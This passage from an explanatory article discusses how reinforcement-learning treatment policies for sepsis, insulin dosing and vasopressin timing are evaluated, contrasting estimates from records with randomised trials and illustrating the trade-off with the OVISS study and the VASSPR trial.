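For 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, the team took the opposite approach and mixed every policy with the doctors' estimated behaviour until no patient in a validation group carried more than a tenth of the weight at any step. The language-model policy's advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. After the same mixing, the random policy had the same estimated value as the doctors, 0.330. Mixing makes the estimates more reliable but leaves little difference between the policies to compare. The paper concludes that exact probabilities make evaluation possible but not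 precise, and that its values are not estimates of changes in mortality.

### Keeping the information an evaluation needs

Some evaluations fail whatever estimator is used, because the published data have lost a distinction that the policy depends on. In the earlier example, a four-hour average merged patients with rising and falling blood pressure. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues show that the effect of such a loss depends on the question. If two policies treat the merged patients identically, the data may be enough to compare the policies, even though the data do not determine the value of either one.

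The team's practical example is HeartSteps, a study of a phone app that suggests physical activity. A later version of the app used a rule based on whether the user had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. The team grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into longer periods and checked how often this made the rule's answer uncertain at 6,590 decision times. With 5-minute periods, 6.4–6.9% of the answers were uncertain, depending on where the periods began, and with 30-minute periods, 33–51% were. Adding back the recorded 40-minute total resolved all the uncertain answers.

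Storing the inputs a policy uses can therefore be a better remedy than finer time steps. For example, if a sepsis policy depends on the lowest blood pressure in the past hour, a dataset with 4-hour windows could keep that number for each decision, which would take far less space than the full chart.

### Why a held-out test set can miss the error

Researchers normally test a policy on patients they kept out of training, which guards well against false results caused by chance. If six patients happened to survive an unusual treatment in the training data, other patients who received it will probably do worse, and the policy's estimated value will fall. But testing on held-out patients cannot reveal an error that affects the training and test data in the same way.

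In the earlier example, a drug lowers mortality from 30% to 20%, but the records omit the treatment for 40% of treated survivors. Recorded mortality is therefore 29.4% with the drug and 22.7% without it. If researchers split the 2,000 patients randomly into two halves, each half will have about the same two rates. An algorithm trained on one half will learn to withhold the drug, and testing this policy on the other half will appear to confirm that it lowers mortality from 25% to 22.7%. Withholding the drug would actually raise mortality to 30%.

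More test patients make the false result look more certain. With 660 patients labelled "untreated" in the test half, the 95% interval is 19.5% to 25.9%. With a hundred times as many, it narrows to between 22.4% and 23.0%. Both intervals exclude the true figure of 30%.

The same happens with errors that researchers introduce when they prepare the data. In the insulin simulation, policies learned from windowed data achieved as little as a third of the returns that fitted Q evaluation predicted, because the evaluation used data with the same windows. Frost and colleagues call this weakness "undetectable by standard retrospective evaluation methods" when the evaluation data have been resampled similarly. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

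Testing a policy on another hospital's data helps only if those data have different errors from the original data. The AI Clinician's test patients came from 128 other ICUs, but its developers divided both sets of records into 4-hour windows. Doctors in those ICUs presumably also gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways that neither database records.

A better test set would take its labels from another source, such as infusion pump logs, and keep the actual times of decisions. It could reveal treatments missing from the records and the effects of grouping data into time windows. It would not remove confounding, because a pump log records what a patient received but not why the doctor chose it.

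## Why testing on patients answers what records cannot

In *online testing*, doctors use a policy on new patients and researchers record what happens. If $n$ patients take part and patient $i$ has a total reward of $G_i$, the estimate of the policy's value is a plain average:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i$$

This calculation needs no weights, no model of the doctors' usual behaviour and no predicted outcomes. A randomised trial adds a second group, randomly assigned to usual care, and compares the two groups' averages.

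### Five conditions for a correct estimate

An estimate from records is reliable only if five conditions hold. A randomised trial meets most of them by design, but researchers using records often cannot tell from the data when one has failed.

| Condition | Does a randomised trial secure it? | Can records alone reveal a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels are correct | The main comparison doesn't need them | Rarely, because an omitted drug looks like no drug |
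| Nothing unrecorded drives both treatment and outcome | Yes, apart from chance differences | No |
| The data contain the policy's actions | Yes, if doctors follow the policy | Usually, by counting, unless false labels hide the gap |
| Enough patient histories match the policy | Yes, if the trial is large enough | Yes, from the effective sample size |
| Timing and patients resemble future use | Timing yes, patients only partly | Patients partly, timing rarely |

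In a trial, the randomisation list shows which policy each patient was meant to receive, so a gap in the chart does not move anyone from one group to the other. In the earlier example, a helpful drug looked harmful because staff failed to chart it for many survivors. If researchers had randomised those 2,000 patients, they would still count 200 deaths in one group of 1,000 and 300 in the other. They would need accurate records of deaths, but those are much easier to obtain than accurate records of infusions.

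Random assignment also tends to balance the groups on factors that doctors know about but the data don't include. If half of all patients are frail, the share in a group of 1,000 will be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, whether or not anyone recorded frailty. The confidence interval for the treatment effect already allows for chance differences of that size. Patients need to be randomized only once, when they enter the trial, because researchers compare whole courses of treatment. An analysis of records has to assume that, at every decision, no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome.

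In a trial, every patient assigned to the policy counts towards the estimate of its value. In the earlier calculation, where doctors agreed with the policy on 60% of decisions, only about 25 of 19,275 recorded patients matched it on all 13 decisions. A trial that assigned 100 patients to that policy would have four times as many.

Trial results can apply to a narrower range of patients than results from records. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, screened 305 people with type 2 diabetes and enrolled 149, excluding anyone with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. A hospital database includes such patients, so it may represent future patients better. But a bedside trial tests the policy with the information available when each decision is made, even if some entries are late or missing. A database divided into time windows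 may not reproduce those conditions.

### Three trials among fifty studies

Few researchers have tested on patients. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, two used a simulator and three included a prospective human trial. Those three trials had 36 patients in total.

| Trial | Patients and design | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | 4 patients, alternating with standard stimulation | Stimulation energy and symptoms | 20–55% less energy, mostly similar symptoms |
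| Insulin for type 2 diabetes | 16 inpatients for 5 days, no control group | Mean daily blood glucose | Fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Training for incontinence after prostate surgery | 16 patients for 3 months, no control group | Feasibility and symptoms | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a learned policy on four patients with electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Standard devices send pulses of a fixed strength, while the learned policy adjusted the strength every two seconds. The sessions took place at monthly visits and lasted 5 to 20 minutes. Between any two sessions of learned control, patients had a session of standard stimulation. The policy used less energy than standard stimulation, and the difference was statistically significant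 for all four patients. The evidence that it controlled symptoms equally well is weaker, because the team inferred this from the lack of a significant difference, and small samples often miss real differences.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) described the insulin system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. The share of time that patients' glucose was in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last. But these patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so their glucose would probably have improved under ordinary care too.

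Ying and colleagues later reported a randomised trial of the same system, separate from the three in the review. Over five days, glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with senior specialists, a difference of 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The team had decided in advance to call the system "noninferior" if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, which it did. The earlier trial showed a gain of 24 points but had no control group. Although the two trials measured slightly different things, the much smaller difference in the controlled trial suggests that most of the earlier improvement did not depend on the algorithm.

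In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an app that adjusts pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules. They call their findings exploratory. Incontinence after this surgery typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so many patients would have improved over a three-month trial without the app.

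None of the three trials concerned sepsis. Most of the evidence for using such algorithms to individualise fluid strategies is retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026).

### Why glucose control came first

Insulin lowers glucose within hours, and a sensor under the skin can measure glucose day and night, so each patient provides a precise outcome within days. Ying and colleagues calculated that 142 patients would be enough, allowing for dropouts. Mortality, by contrast, gives only one yes-or-no result per patient. VASSPR, a trial of the drug vasopressin in septic shock, planned for about 2,050 patients. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-percentage-point drop in mortality, according to *Protocol and Statistical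 Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025).

Frequent readings make supervision safer because a doctor can see glucose falling and reduce the next dose. Researchers also have a well-established simulator for diabetes, and both simulator studies in the review by Frost and colleagues were about glucose control.

However, glucose is only a stand-in for what matters to patients, such as avoiding blindness and kidney failure, and a five-day trial cannot measure those outcomes. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews a growing number of randomised trials, but the systems tested use many techniques, not only reinforcement learning.

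Low-risk actions are also easier to test. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports a trial in which the algorithm's actions were text messages about taking medicine. A badly chosen message does little harm. Even so, the trial had too few patients, given the variation in how regularly they took their pills.

### Objections to the argument

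Clinicians can refuse a recommendation, so even in a trial, patients may not receive the treatment they were assigned. Suppose a policy would lower mortality from 30% to 20% if doctors always followed it, but they give usual care instead to a random 30% of the patients assigned to it. Mortality in that group would be 23%, and the trial would show a benefit of 7 percentage points instead of 10. Seven points is the correct estimate of the benefit when a hospital introduces the system and doctors remain free to ignore it. Zhao calls the combination of the system's advice and the clinicians' responses a joint human–AI policy.

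Leaving out the patients whose doctors overrode the policy would bring confounding back. Suppose the policy has no effect, and 300 of the 1,000 patients assigned to it die. Doctors override it for the 300 sickest patients, half of whom die. Among the other 700, 150 die, or 21%. The death rate in the control group is 30%, so the policy seems to prevent more than a quarter of deaths. Researchers therefore use *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, the problem hardly arose because doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations.

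A more serious objection is that mortality trials are expensive. VASSPR's planners expected about 30% of patients never to need a dose at which its two strategies differ. The better strategy would therefore have to lower mortality among the rest by nearly 8 points to produce a 5.4-point drop overall. Smaller benefits could easily go undetected, even though they would still save many lives.

Records don't avoid this problem, because a policy's effective sample size can be tiny even in a large database. Adding more records also doesn't remove bias. Trials can also be made cheaper. In VASSPR, every patient with septic shock at the 13 hospitals enters the trial, each hospital switches strategy every month, and the researchers take most of their data from routine records and death registers. Trials can also use an outcome that carries more information than survival alone, such as the days alive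 and out of hospital that Peake and colleagues used in ARISE FLUIDS.

Records do let a team compare hundreds of policies on a computer, while a trial usually compares two or three. Gao and colleagues used estimates from past sessions to help choose which policies to try at the next visit. For six policies per patient, they also checked these estimates against the results in the clinic. A simulator trained on each patient's own data generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did.

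But their data were unusually good for this purpose. The device logged the strength of the pulses it delivered, and in early sessions it chose the strength at random within a safe range, so the choice did not depend on anything a doctor knew but had not recorded. ICU records of vasopressors have neither advantage. Screening policies on these records can still eliminate poor candidates, but the policy with the highest estimate among hundreds may rank first because of chance or bias.

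Some policies are too dangerous to try. No ethics committee would let researchers withhold vasopressors at random from the sickest patients, and records can't show what would happen if doctors have never withheld the drugs from such patients. Researchers can instead test smaller departures from practice. Gao and colleagues set a lower limit on the random pulse strength, and VASSPR compares two strategies that are both within the range of usual care. A treatment far from current practice might still be better, but neither trials nor records would show this until doctors had reason to move toward it.

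### The evidence ladder

Zhao's *evidence ladder* arranges the work between an idea and routine use in six rungs. Each can rule out a different kind of failure.

| Rung | Question | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the real clinical decision? | Rewards or actions that make no clinical sense |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Policies that depend on treatments with few records |
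| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | Policies that score no better than doctors or simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Gains that vanish with another reward or group of patients |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Policies that fail at the bedside |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Unnoticed decline as patients and practice change |

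A trial cannot replace the lower rungs. For example, if the reward favours short stays, a policy might send patients home too early and still do well in a trial that measures length of stay. Zhao also argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. By that standard, a system that controls a vasopressor pump needs much stronger evidence than one that suggests a daily walk.

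Before a controlled trial, Zhao recommends replay and simulation, validation at other sites, silent deployment and limited decision support.

Simulation can reveal a policy that fails even under simplified conditions. The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator gives each virtual patient their own insulin sensitivity, sugar stores and rate of stomach emptying, and it ends the run if glucose becomes dangerously high or low. A policy that repeatedly ends runs this way should not reach patients. Passing is weaker evidence because, as Frost and colleagues note, the simulator offers far fewer observations than real care.

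Simulators learned from records can also reproduce the records' errors. Wang and colleagues trained their insulin policy on a patient model learned from the records of nearly 13,000 inpatients. At another hospital, the model's glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 2.3 mmol/L, almost as much as the improvement in their trial. These errors may partly cancel out over many patients. But even if the model predicted accurately for the doses doctors normally give, it could still be wrong about unusual ones.

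**Silent deployment** means running the system on live data without showing its recommendations to staff. It can reveal missing inputs and recommendations that arrive too late or make no sense. If a nurse charts a drip late, the system may recommend starting a drug that is already running. A retrospective test would miss this if it used the corrected chart. However, silent deployment can't show whether the advice would help, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose. Any estimate of the policy's value is therefore still off-policy.

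Supervised use shows whether clinicians understand and accept the advice. Wang and colleagues first compared their system with 15 doctors on 40 past cases. The system's doses differed from those set by an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Specialists then reviewed its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. When they reviewed it again at least two weeks later, they were willing to adopt 77.5% of the plans, more than at first. Such a review rules out advice that specialists find plainly unacceptable, but their agreement does not show that the advice improves outcomes. Growing acceptance can also mean that doctors have stopped checking carefully, a risk known as automation bias.

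Only a randomised comparison can show whether patients do better with the system than without it. Monitoring has to continue afterwards because patients and treatments change, and because the system's advice affects the records that researchers would use to retrain it.

### The case of vasopressin

Vasopressin is a hormone that doctors add when norepinephrine alone does not keep blood pressure high enough. Current guidelines suggest adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25–0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, but the best time to start is uncertain.

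*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start vasopressin. The study covered 14,453 patients in four datasets. It used 3,608 Californian patients for training, 628 for internal validation and 10,217 from other hospitals for external validation, according to an ESICM summary of the same title (2025).

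Lesnick, reviewing the study for the medical digest JournalFeed, gives the main differences between the model and the doctors:

| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median start after onset of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If mortality were 33%, as VASSPR's planners expected with late vasopressin, that odds ratio would correspond to a fall to about 28.5%. The external validation makes it unlikely that the result is specific to five Californian hospitals, but it would not remove a bias common to all the hospitals.

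Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the study did not capture important influences on survival, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. The study's E-value was only 1.46, and by the same formula, a hidden factor with a risk ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. Hidden influences of that size are plausible in septic shock.

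The model's reward is another weakness. The model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Murray and colleagues warn that these small rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for death. This matters especially for vasopressin, because reducing the need for norepinephrine is its best-established effect. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed this effect without finding lower overall mortality. The model may therefore recommend vasopressin so often partly because it gains points when the norepinephrine dose falls, which vasopressin can bring about whether or not it saves lives.

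The simple rules that OVISS used for comparison were also easy to beat, according to Murray and colleagues. One rule started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.7, far above the level at which guidelines suggest adding it. A rule that starts vasopressin at 0.25 would be a better comparison. If that rule did as well as the model, hospitals would not need the model.

Trial results are less encouraging than the OVISS estimate but do not contradict it. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Applied to 33% mortality, that gives about 31% (29% to 34%). These trials mostly tested whether to give the drug rather than when. In VASST, which had 778 patients, 28-day mortality among those with less severe shock was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. This fits the idea of starting early,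 but it comes from a subgroup in a trial that found no overall benefit. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes records suggesting instead that survival depended on how ill patients were when they started the drug, not on the exact timing.

No trial of the OVISS model appears to have begun. A trial called VASSPR, which started enrolling in February 2024, before the OVISS paper came out, tests a related question. In some months, a hospital's nurses start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and in other months they wait until it reaches 0.4. Doctors can depart from either strategy, and the analysis is by intention to treat. ClinicalTrialsFind's copy of the registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, and the results do not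 appear to be out.

If patients do better with the lower threshold, this will support OVISS's general advice to start earlier. It will not show that the model chooses the right moment for each patient, because VASSPR uses the same threshold for everyone. Testing that would require a trial that assigns some patients to the model and others to a fixed threshold, perhaps the 0.20 at which the model typically starts the drug.
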